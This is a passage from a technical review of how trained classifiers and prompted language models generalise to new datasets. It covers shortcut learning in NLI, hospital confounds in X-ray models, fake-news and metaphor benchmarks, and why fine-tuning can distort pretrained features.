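Hiding the premise can't detect a shortcut that involves both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers assume a hypothesis follows whenever all its words occur in the premise. MultiNLI's training set contains 2,158 pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to.

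McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which the rule applies to every pair but is right for only half of them. A program generated its 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctors", but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The test covers the general rule and two narrower versions of it. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test items. Its scores on HANS follow.

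| What the hypothesis is made of | Accuracy when it follows | Accuracy when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise, in any order | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words from the premise | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | 98% | 16% |

BERT's overall accuracy on HANS is about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Nearly all of its mistakes were on pairs that break the rule, whereas a classifier that simply found the items hard would also make mistakes on pairs that fit it. Crowd workers did find HANS harder than MultiNLI, with 76% accuracy compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study. But they did about equally well on pairs where the hypothesis follows (75%) and pairs where it doesn't (77%), so they were probably not using the rule.

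McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, enlarging it by about 8%. BERT now scored 100% on HANS, so its design had not prevented it from learning the distinction. Its accuracy on MultiNLI's own test items hardly changed (from 84.1% to 84.4%), so that score could hardly be used to tell a classifier with the shortcut from one without it.

The improvement carried over only partly to other sentences. On a separate set of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, accuracy on pairs that break the rule rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. In another run, McCoy and colleagues' extra examples included passive premises that don't support the hypothesis but none that do. BERT then scored 0% on passive premises that do support it, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive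 premise never supports the hypothesis.

HANS measures how accurate a classifier is when the rule fails, but not how often the rule fails in ordinary data. The 261 pairs that contradict the rule make up less than 0.1% of MultiNLI's training set. On a new dataset with a similar share of these pairs, a classifier that got all of them wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The shortcut could explain a ten-point drop only if these pairs were far more common in the new dataset.

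### Tracing a confound

A confound is a factor that is correlated with both the label and some feature of the item, so that the feature predicts the label without being a sign of it. The hospital that took an X-ray can be a confound if its patients are unusually ill and its images have a recognisable look. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana hospital network. The researchers trained one network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, and tested each on X-rays from other patients. The table gives the AUC for each test.

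| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai looks far better than the others, with an AUC of 0.931 on X-rays from the same two hospitals. But within each hospital, it did about as well as the network trained there alone, so most of its advantage seems to come from telling the hospitals apart. A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of their X-rays, partly from details such as the markers for the left and right sides of the body. Ranking the pooled X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate would give an AUC of 0.861.

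To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built several training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When one had a rate of about 9% and the other about 1%, the network's score on the training hospitals rose, but it did significantly worse in Indiana than at those hospitals.

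This is much stronger evidence than the table, where differences in labelling could explain some of the gaps. Curators labelled the Indiana X-rays by hand, while two different programs extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from doctors' reports. But differences in labelling can't explain why the gap changed when only the balance of cases between hospitals changed.

The shortcut raised the network's score on its own dataset, but whether it made the network worse elsewhere is less clear. The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in AUC from its own data to the Indiana data (11.6 points), yet it had the highest AUC in Indiana. That comparison is uncertain because the Indiana data include only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for that AUC runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Still, these results give a user in Indiana no reason to prefer a network with a smaller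 drop.

Datasets for detecting Covid-19 are a more extreme case. They often took their positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so any sign of the source also predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined systems trained on such data with methods that show which parts of an image influence the output. They found that the systems relied on confounds rather than signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals despite having appeared accurate. They also warn that a good score at another hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too.

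*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests for particular cues directly, using classifiers that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a Covid-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can't rule out cues that no one has built a classifier to detect.

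In datasets of abusive language, authors and topics can be confounds. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) showed that a few people had written most of the abusive posts in a popular collection of tweets. Words such as "football" and "commentator" were among the strongest predictors of abuse because of how the collectors had searched for tweets. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) found that leading classifiers did worse on this collection when no author appeared in both the training and test data. A drop on a split by author is easier to interpret than a drop on another team's dataset because the labelling rule stays the same, although new authors may also write about new topics.

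### Separating a shortcut from other causes

A dataset may contain a shortcut that contributes little to a classifier's poor score on other datasets. When Fomin removed the features identified as shortcuts from a malicious-prompt detector, its AUC barely changed. A different labelling rule or harder items in the new dataset could also lower the score. Three experiments would help tell these causes apart, because each would change the score on the new dataset in a different way.

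| Experiment | If a shortcut caused the drop | If a new labelling rule did | If harder items did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the link between the cue and the label in the training data | Score rises | No change | No change |
| Relabel the new items under the old rule | No change | Score rises | No change |
| Train the same classifier on the new dataset | Score rises | Score rises | Score stays low |

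Zech and colleagues' experiment with pneumonia rates and McCoy and colleagues' retraining both belong to the first row. Relabelling takes more human work but also shows the highest score any classifier could achieve. If the old rule gives a different label to 12% of the new items, a classifier that follows the old rule perfectly will score 88% on the new dataset. A transfer matrix already includes the result of training on the new dataset. That classifier may score well by learning the new dataset's shortcuts, so it helps to check how well people do on the same items.

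The controlled study of AI-text detectors by Xia and colleagues comes close to separating the three causes. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts did badly on news. Labelling can't explain this, because the same rule applied to every source, and neither can difficulty, because news was not too hard for detectors trained on it. The detectors must have learned something specific to the abstracts, though the researchers could not trace the drop in performance to any single linguistic feature.

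## Trained and prompted models compared on the same datasets

A trained classifier's lower score on a new dataset is a reason to use a prompted model only if the prompted model scores higher on that dataset. A fair test runs both models on the same items from several datasets that the classifier was not trained on.

### Ten fake-news datasets

Dell'Oglio and colleagues compared 12 methods on the same datasets. Nine are trained classifiers: three that use word counts, three older types of neural network, the encoders BERT and DeBERTa, and MERMAID, which combines several specialised networks and is meant for unfamiliar subjects. The other three are language models they only prompted: Llama3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Zephyr-7B. The number before the "B" in each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters.

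The researchers ran four experiments. In the first, they trained and tested each classifier on the same dataset. In the second, they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other nine. In the third, they trained it on 200 items from each of the ten datasets and tested it on the remaining items. In the fourth, they trained it on nine datasets and tested it on the one left out. They used MERMAID only in the last two, because it needs several datasets to learn from. The prompted models answered the test items of each experiment without any training.

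The published scores are labelled F1, but they match accuracy. In the first experiment, for example, Qwen classified every test item in the FakeVsSatire dataset as fake. About 58% of those items are fake, so its accuracy was about 0.58, the same as the published score. The F1 for fake items would be 0.74, and the macro-F1 would be 0.37.

The table compares DeBERTa, the best trained classifier in the first experiment, with Qwen3-32B, the best of the zero-shot models. Qwen's scores come from the fourth experiment.

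| Dataset | DeBERTa, trained on this dataset | DeBERTa, this dataset left out | Qwen3-32B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity (gossip) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Cidii (Islamic issues) | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| FakeVsSatire (politics) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Fakes (war in Syria) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Horne (politics) | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Infodemic (Covid-19) | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Isot (mixed news) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
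| LIAR-PLUS (political statements) | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| NDF (Notre-Dame fire) | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Politifact (politics) | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

DeBERTa's average falls from 0.83 in the first experiment to 0.60 in the fourth, where the test dataset is missing from its training data. Qwen averages 0.73 in both, 10 points behind DeBERTa in the first and 14 points ahead in the fourth. Choosing Qwen's prompt from three templates can't explain a lead of this size.

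The published results contain some errors. Qwen's scores on FakeVsSatire and Fakes are given as 0.52 and 0.57, but the separate results for real and fake items imply that the two were swapped, so the table above reverses them. This doesn't affect the mean or the standard deviation. More seriously, logistic regression and BERT have identical scores on all ten left-out datasets, as do the support vector machine and one of the older neural networks. The separate results for real and fake items differ between these methods, so somebody probably copied a row by mistake. It is safer to ignore all four methods' averages on the left-out datasets.

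### How firm the reversal is

Qwen's average lead over DeBERTa on left-out datasets is 14 points, but about 60% of it comes from two of the ten datasets, Cidii and NDF. Without them, the average lead would be 7 points. If the ten datasets were a random sample of fake-news datasets, a 95% confidence interval for the average lead would run from about 1 to 27 points. So a prompted model probably does better than DeBERTa on an unfamiliar fake-news dataset, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

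The choice of metric matters less, since the ranking still reverses under macro-F1, which is calculated from the separate results for the two classes. DeBERTa averages 0.83 to Qwen's 0.69 on DeBERTa's own datasets, but 0.55 to Qwen's 0.70 on left-out ones.

DeBERTa got its worst results by labelling almost everything fake. When each dataset was left out of training, it labelled 95% of the real items in Cidii, 95% of the real statements in LIAR-PLUS and 83% of the real items in NDF as fake. A program that answered "real" every time would have scored 0.58, 0.56 and 0.61 on these datasets, well above DeBERTa's 0.44, 0.45 and 0.47. One possible reason is that Isot, which contains only news articles, supplied over 60% of the training items in these cases. A classifier that had learned to recognise Isot's real articles might treat any other kind of text as fake, and all three datasets contain social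 media posts or short statements.

DeBERTa still had some ability to separate real from fake, however. It called very few Cidii items real, but 80% of those were real, compared with 58% of the whole dataset. A different threshold might therefore recover part of the loss. AUC would show how much, but Dell'Oglio and colleagues don't report it. Choosing the new threshold would also require either labelled items from the new dataset or a good estimate of how many are fake.

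Qwen fell behind on three datasets, two of them (FakeVsSatire and Horne) because they count satirical articles as real. Qwen's prompt defined real news as "factually accurate, verifiable, and presented objectively", which satire is not, so Qwen labelled 99% of the satire in FakeVsSatire as fake. DeBERTa did little better when trained without FakeVsSatire, labelling 87% of the satire as fake. It learned to recognise satire only when its training included that dataset. A sentence about satire in the prompt might have raised Qwen's score, but none of the three templates had one.

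Conflicting labels for satire don't seem to be why DeBERTa transfers badly to the other datasets. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues repeated the fourth experiment without FakeVsSatire and Horne in the training data, DeBERTa's average on the remaining eight datasets stayed at 0.58. Its scores on individual datasets changed a lot, rising 13 points on Cidii and falling 9 on Celebrity, even though the two removed datasets make up only about 1% of the training items. The score on one left-out dataset can evidently depend on small details of the training data.

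### No gap, but no less spread

Qwen's and DeBERTa's scores vary about equally across the ten left-out datasets, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 for each model. Qwen's scores range from 0.52 to 0.92 and DeBERTa's from 0.44 to 0.83. Qwen's macro-F1 varies slightly more than DeBERTa's, with a standard deviation of 0.18 compared with 0.16. Qwen will probably score higher than DeBERTa on a new dataset, but its score is no easier to predict.

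Much of Qwen's spread seems to come from differences in difficulty between datasets. A DeBERTa trained on the same dataset it was tested on scored only 0.47 on Fakes and 0.63 on LIAR-PLUS. The wording of the Fakes articles may not show which reports are fabricated. One way to adjust for difficulty is to measure how far each model scores below the DeBERTa trained on the test dataset. Qwen's shortfall averages 10 points and never exceeds 25, while the left-out DeBERTa's averages 24 and reaches 53. The standard deviation of the shortfall is 10 points for Qwen and 16 for the left-out DeBERTa. Qwen is more consistent by this measure, but calculating it requires a classifier trained on the new dataset.

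The other prompted models scored lower. Llama3-8B averaged about 0.7 on the left-out datasets and Zephyr-7B averaged 0.65, barely above the 0.63 of MERMAID, the best trained classifier in this experiment. So a weak prompted model may have little advantage over a trained classifier designed for unfamiliar data. However, MERMAID's standard deviation (0.14) was no smaller than DeBERTa's.

### What labelled examples add

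A large amount of training data from elsewhere was a poor substitute for a small amount from the right dataset. In the fourth experiment, DeBERTa learned from between 27,000 and 71,000 items, none of them from the test dataset, and averaged 0.60. In the third, it learned from only 2,000 items, of which 200 came from the test dataset, and averaged 0.81. That is only 2 points below its average after training on the full datasets, and 7 points above Qwen's average on the same test items. A user who can label 200 items from a new source may therefore do better with a trained classifier. (Its score would then be an in-dataset score, with no promise that the classifier would do as well on the next source.)

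The size of a single training dataset is also a poor predictor of how well a classifier transfers. DeBERTa scored an average of 0.68 on the other datasets with broad topics when trained on the 500 articles in Celebrity. It averaged 0.47 when trained on all 44,271 articles in Isot, although it was almost perfect on Isot itself.

Few-shot prompting helped when the examples came from the test dataset. Adding three real and three fake items to the prompt raised Qwen's average from 0.73 to 0.75, Llama's from 0.71 to 0.74 and Zephyr's from 0.66 to 0.67. With examples from the other nine datasets, Qwen's average fell by 0.01, Zephyr's rose by about as much and Llama's hardly changed. The effect on a single dataset could be much larger. On Isot, six examples from Isot raised Llama's score from 0.73 to 0.88, while six from the other datasets lowered it from 0.74 to 0.63.

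Results also depended on which examples the researchers drew. They repeated the left-out test three times with different examples, and Qwen's score on Cidii averaged 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.01 or less on the other datasets. In a separate test, they gave the model the six training items most similar to each text instead of six random ones. This raised Qwen's average by about 3 points, but the pool of examples included items from the test dataset, so the gain may not carry over to a dataset with no labelled items.

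### Metaphors and labelling rules

A smaller gap does not guarantee that a prompted model will do better on new data. *Cross-Dataset Stability of Expert-Informed Skill Prompting and Fine-Tuning for Chinese Metaphor Identification* (Wu and Liu, 2026) compares four systems that decide whether a Chinese sentence contains a metaphor. The first is a fine-tuned encoder of the BERT family. The other three use the language model Qwen3.6-27B, one with fine-tuning, one with a plain prompt, and one with a prompt that includes a procedure based on how linguists identify metaphors. The procedure is to compare an expression's meaning in context with its more basic meaning, and to accept a metaphor only if the two contrast and the sentence invites a comparison between them.

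Both fine-tuned systems were trained on the CMRE dataset. Wu and Liu tested all four systems on new CMRE sentences and on two other datasets, CCIME and CMC, after removing sentences also found in the CMRE training or development data. The scores are macro-F1, in per cent.

| System | CMRE | CCIME | CMC | Mean of CCIME and CMC | Range over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 91.8 | 76.7 | 84.7 | 80.7 | 15.1 |
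| Fine-tuned Qwen | 91.2 | 76.8 | 90.3 | 83.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, plain prompt | 81.9 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 78.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, expert procedure | 79.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 4.1 |

Here both fine-tuned systems scored higher on average than the plain prompt on the unfamiliar datasets. The plain prompt had a much smaller gap than fine-tuned BERT (3.1 points compared with 11.1), but its scores varied more widely. It was the best system on CMC and the worst on CCIME.

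A difference in labelling rules probably explains much of the poor performance on CCIME. CMRE counts similes (open comparisons such as "he fought like a lion") as metaphors, while CCIME labels similes and exaggerations as non-metaphors. A classifier that had learned CMRE's rule should still find CCIME's metaphors but also flag its similes. Fine-tuned BERT's errors fit this explanation well. It found about 90% of the metaphors in both CMRE and CCIME, but it wrongly flagged 35% of the non-metaphors in CCIME, compared with about 7% in CMRE and about 10% in CMC. These false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

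This conflict also affected Qwen with the plain prompt, which flagged 54% of CCIME's non-metaphors, more than either fine-tuned system did, although it had never been trained on CMRE's labels. Qwen presumably counts many similes and exaggerations as metaphors. If a prompt doesn't state a labelling rule, the model applies whatever rule it learned in training, which may suit one dataset and not another.

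Adding the expert procedure made Qwen stricter about what it labeled a metaphor. On CCIME, false alarms fell from 319 to 149, and Qwen missed only one more metaphor. On the other two datasets, total errors rose, because missed metaphors increased from 88 to 138 on CMRE and from 25 to 82 on CMC, while false alarms fell by only 29 and 12. The range of scores across the three datasets shrank to 4 points because the score rose by 16 points on CCIME, where it had been lowest, and fell by 3 and 8 points on the other two.

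The procedure may therefore have worked on CCIME because it happened to agree with that dataset's rule. If so, its even scores would not extend to a dataset with a different rule. Wu and Liu suggest this explanation, along with other differences between the datasets. They wrote the procedure without using any test sentences, so they did not fit it to CCIME. They did not relabel CCIME's similes by CMRE's rule, which would show how much the rule contributed, or state each dataset's rule in a prompt, which would show whether a prompted model can adapt to it.

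Some of the differences are also too small to rank the systems. The fine-tuned scores are averages over three training runs, and on CCIME the runs of fine-tuned Qwen had a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Fine-tuned Qwen's 0.6-point lead over the expert procedure on new data could easily be chance. Each prompted score comes from a single run, and adding a fourth dataset can greatly change a range calculated over three.

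### Other tasks on which training wins or ties

In the metaphor study, training did best when Wu and Liu fine-tuned the same language model they prompted. Fomin compared a trained probe with the same language model used as a judge and found more mixed results. The probe did better on hidden instructions, while the judge did better on openly harmful requests.

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compares nine zero-shot language models, including GPT-5, with existing fine-tuned classifiers on 14 test sets in English and five South Slavic languages. The tasks were to identify the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, the topic of speeches and news articles, and the genre of web pages. Each group of test sets had one classifier fine-tuned for its task.

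The ten systems were ranked on every test set, with 1 as the best rank. GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.29, GPT-4o 2.36, the fine-tuned classifiers 3.21 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.50. The other six language models averaged between 5.36 and 10.00. The fine-tuned classifiers therefore ranked better on average than seven of the nine language models, but average ranks don't show how many points separated them.

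Most of the language models matched or beat the fine-tuned classifier on sentiment, but the fine-tuned classifiers beat most of them on genre and topic. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues attribute this difference to the labels. Positive, negative and neutral are broad notions that a language model has already learned, whereas the boundaries between 8 genres or 22 policy topics depend on the guidelines the labellers followed. The language models received only brief definitions of the labels. A classifier can learn the boundaries from thousands of labelled examples, which is an advantage as long as the new dataset was labelled with the same boundaries.

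The fine-tuned classifiers in these tests had learned from data similar to the test sets, with the same labels, so their scores lie between in-dataset and cross-dataset scores. The genre classifier had the test closest to a cross-dataset one, since it had trained on English and Slovenian pages and the test sets included Croatian and Macedonian ones. It clearly beat the language models on the South Slavic pages. But those test sets have only 80 pages each, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 15 points, and the researchers had removed the more difficult pages. The English pages were a random sample from the web, with the difficult ones left in. The fine-tuned classifiers' average rank was 4.67 across the three English test sets, worse than their 2.82 on the South Slavic ones.

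The same study provides a rare measure of how much a prompted model's score drops when the data change but the labelling method doesn't. Its English and South Slavic parliamentary test sets were built in the same way. Macro-F1 was on average 2 to 7 points lower in the South Slavic languages than in English for sentiment, and 3 to 10 points lower for topic. GPT-5's score dropped by 2 points for sentiment and 5 for topic. These drops are much smaller than the differences between Qwen's scores on the fake-news datasets, which varied in subject, type of text and labelling rule.

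### Levels without any training on the task

Comparisons on a few datasets can't show how widely a model's scores vary across tasks. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models on 22 English datasets covering sentiment, topic, intent and emotion, without training any of them on examples from those datasets. The benchmark therefore has no scores from models trained on the same datasets for comparison, but it shows how high the scores are, and how much they vary, for several kinds of model that can classify items from a description of the labels.

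Besides prompting language models, Aarab tried three approaches. The first uses classifiers trained for natural language inference, which judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. The text is the premise and a description of each label is a hypothesis, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive". The chosen label is the one that follows most clearly from the text. The second uses embedding models, which turn the text and the labels into lists of numbers, and the chosen label is the one whose list is most similar to the text's. The third uses rerankers, which search engines use to score how relevant a document is to a query. Here, the text is the query and the label descriptions are the documents. All three kinds of model were trained on other tasks, so they are neither trained classifiers for these tasks nor prompted models in the usual sense.

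| Best model of each kind | Mean macro-F1 | Standard deviation over datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker (Qwen3-Reranker-8B) | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Prompted language model (Mistral-Nemo, 12B) | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Embedding model (GTE-large) | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Inference classifier (DeBERTa-v3-large) | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The standard deviations are larger than the 0.13 for fake news, but they aren't comparable with it because the datasets in BTZSC have between 2 and 77 classes, and choosing among 77 intents is much harder than choosing between two. The best reranker averaged 0.92 on sentiment and 0.49 on emotion. The six sentiment datasets give a fairer measure of spread, since nearly all of them have two classes. On these, the standard deviation was 0.06 for the best reranker, 0.08 for Qwen3-8B and 0.17 for Mistral-Nemo. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Nemo had almost the same average over all 22 datasets (0.66 and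 0.67), so even when two models have similar averages, the scores of one can vary much more across datasets for the same task.

A model's scores can also vary little because it rarely does well. Llama-3.2-3B had a standard deviation of only 0.12 over the 22 datasets, half that of Mistral-Nemo, but its average score was 0.43.

Aarab found that rerankers kept improving with size, and that the best one beat every prompted language model in the test. Prompting a chat model is therefore not always the most accurate way to classify without labelled examples at a given model size. The largest prompted model had 12 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show whether a reranker would beat a leading language model.

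### Unequal models

The prompted model is usually far larger than the trained classifier. In the fake-news study, Qwen has about 32 billion parameters, roughly 230 times DeBERTa's 139 million. Qwen may do better on left-out datasets because it is larger and was trained on more text, rather than because it was not fitted to labelled examples. The metaphor study removes the size difference by fine-tuning and prompting the same model, and the fine-tuned version did better on new data than the plain prompt.

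The language models may also have seen the test items, or discussions of them, in their training data, since most of these datasets are public. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues kept all their test sets private except the one for sentiment, the task on which the language models did best against the fine-tuned classifier. But sentiment may also be the easiest of the tasks to describe in a prompt, so this result doesn't prove that earlier exposure helped.

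Most of the language models in these comparisons are small open ones, not the strongest of 2026. The most prominent exception is GPT-5, from August 2025, which appears only in the South Slavic study. Current leading models may well score higher, since larger models did better in the fake-news study, where the average rose from 0.65 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.73 for the 32-billion one. But newer models don't always classify better. GPT-5 did not beat GPT-4o on every South Slavic test set, although the GPT-4o version tested was a year older.

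## Controlled experiments on why prompted models lose less

A prompted model usually differs from a trained classifier in three ways at once. Nobody has adjusted its parameters to fit one dataset, it is larger and was trained on more text, and it has seen few or no labelled examples of the task. Any of these could explain why its score drops less on a new dataset. If the advantage comes from size and pre-training, a developer could fine-tune a large model and keep it, but fine-tuning would remove an advantage that comes from leaving the parameters unchanged.

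### More than 350 question-answering models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 language models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. The home dataset was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The other 15 included trivia questions, school science, film plots and medical articles. Some models were trained on all of SQuAD and some on a small sample of it. Others had a few SQuAD examples in the prompt (in-context learning), and the zero-shot models had none.

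The researchers compared each model's F1 on SQuAD with its average F1 on the other datasets, and measured effective robustness as the model's distance from the trend for fully fine-tuned models. The zero-shot and few-shot prompted models were well above that trend, so they tended to score higher on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score.

Part of this is almost automatic, because training on SQuAD raises the fine-tuned models' SQuAD scores but not those of zero-shot models. Two models with the same SQuAD score may also be very unequal, such as a small one trained on SQuAD and a far larger one that wasn't. The model with the highest SQuAD score was fully fine-tuned. It beat the best few-shot prompted model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

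Among the study's fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, larger models were not clearly more robust, though the largest had only about 1.5 billion parameters. Changing fewer parameters did not improve robustness either. Models trained with methods such as LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, followed the same trend as models fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

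When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-type models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples, effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose. But using few examples was not enough to preserve it. Among models trained on a few examples, those given a new output layer followed roughly the same trend as fully fine-tuned models, while those that kept their original output layer and answered in ordinary text stayed above it. The most robust of these were also the largest, so size may explain part of the difference.

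On SearchQA, however, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with search results, most prompted models had no advantage over fine-tuned ones. The exceptions were GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter version of OPT.

### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, removed the difference in model size by testing both methods on the same seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model received 16 labelled examples, either in the prompt or for fine-tuning, from one of two inference datasets, MultiNLI or RTE. The new dataset was part of HANS, the challenge set on which a classifier fails if it assumes that a hypothesis follows whenever all its words occur in the premise. Fine-tuning kept the model's original output layer, and the model answered "Yes" or "No".

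The table gives the average accuracy on HANS after fine-tuning minus the average accuracy with few-shot prompting, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning was clearly ahead of prompting at two model sizes and about level at the largest. Prompting looks better when the prompted model is much larger than the fine-tuned one. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model by 11 points with RTE examples and 7 with MultiNLI examples. According to Mosbach and colleagues, most earlier studies had compared models of different sizes.

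The result is less favourable to fine-tuning than it looks, because accuracy was low throughout. With RTE examples, all the prompted models up to 6.7 billion parameters had about the same average on HANS, which suggests they were guessing, with an accuracy of about 50%. The best average in the comparison, from the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model, was only about 64%. Fine-tuning may have done better at the middle sizes mainly because those models could not use examples in a prompt. Still, the researchers found a similar pattern in Pythia, another family of models, where fine-tuning was ahead by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and by 6 at 12 billion.

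Results for both methods also varied widely with the 16 examples drawn. Fine-tuning results also depended on when training stopped. The figures above come from the stopping point with the best score on the home dataset. Choosing the stopping point by HANS score instead made smaller models look much better, but this requires labels from the new dataset. A few labels may be enough, since the score on 50 random HANS items correlated at 0.99 with the score on the full set over the course of training.

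### Why both results can be right

Awadalla and colleagues found that effective robustness, the amount by which a model's score elsewhere exceeds what the trend predicts from its home score, falls with more training examples. Mosbach and colleagues found that larger models did better on HANS when they trained on more examples, up to 128. Both findings can hold because a model's score elsewhere can rise by less than the trend predicts. Suppose that extra examples raise a model's home score from 60 to 80 and its score elsewhere from 55 to 65. If the trend predicts scores elsewhere of 45 and 62, effective robustness falls from 10 points to 3, although the model has improved on both datasets.

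The new datasets also differ in what they test. A natural dataset such as the collection of medical articles changes the subject, style and kind of question all at once. HANS tests for one shortcut, so a model can do well on it and still fail on medical articles.

A model also has little opportunity to learn that shortcut from 16 examples. The word-overlap rule applies to fewer than 1% of MultiNLI's training pairs, so a random sample of 16 will usually contain none of them. BERT did little better than guessing on HANS after fine-tuning on the whole dataset, though Mosbach and colleagues cite later work in which similar models did well after longer training. Their own experiment shows that fine-tuning need not generalise worse than prompting, but not that a large model would avoid a shortcut after training on hundreds of thousands of examples that reward it.

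Size and pre-training therefore explain part of the prompted models' advantage, and perhaps most of it in studies that compare a very large prompted model with a small encoder. But training on a home dataset can itself make a model score lower on new ones.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) offers one explanation for this harm. Fine-tuning usually adds a new output layer with random values to a pre-trained network and adjusts both at once. The numbers that the network passes to the output layer are called features.

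An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the right answer for an item is x₁ + x₂, and pre-training has already produced exactly that feature, so the output layer only has to multiply it by v = 1. But x₂ is zero in every training item.

A linear probe keeps the feature fixed and learns v = 1 from the training items, so it predicts correctly on all items, including those where x₂ is not zero.

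Fine-tuning that starts from v = 0 also changes the feature. Since x₂ is zero in all the training items, its weight in the feature doesn't affect the training error and stays at 1, while the weight of x₁ changes. With very small training steps, the feature becomes 1.27x₁ + x₂ and v becomes 0.79, so the output is x₁ + 0.79x₂. This is exactly right for every training item, but 21% too low for an item in which only x₂ differs from zero, because the output layer has adapted to the larger weight of x₁ and the weight of x₂ hasn't changed.

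Stopping early would not help, because v rises from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1. Starting from v = 1 would help, because the training error would then be zero from the beginning and training would change nothing. This suggests training a linear probe first and fine-tuning the whole network from there.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks with two linear layers, assuming that the pre-trained features are good and that the new data vary in ways the training data do not. They then tested the three methods on six home image datasets and ten new ones.

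| Method | Mean accuracy, home datasets | Mean accuracy, new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning scored higher than the probe on the original datasets but lower on eight of the ten new ones. The two exceptions were the rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which closely resemble the originals. When the models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art, fine-tuning scored 55.5% and the probe 79.7%. Developers therefore have good reason to fine-tune if they expect new data to be much like the original data, but reason to be careful if they expect a large change.

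The direct evidence that fine-tuning distorts features is weaker than the evidence that training the probe first helps. On one image dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar items by an average of 0.0188 and those of new items by 0.0167. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. Training the probe first reduced both movements to about a twentieth of their size. It may therefore help simply because it keeps the features close to their pre-trained values, whether or not uneven changes were the main problem.

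The account fits the results for question answering, where models that kept their original output layer were more robust than those that received a new one. However, preserving the pre-trained features does not protect a classifier from shortcuts, because an output layer can learn to rely on a misleading feature that pre-training produced. Fomin's probes for malicious prompts left the language model unchanged and still did worse on datasets they were not trained on.

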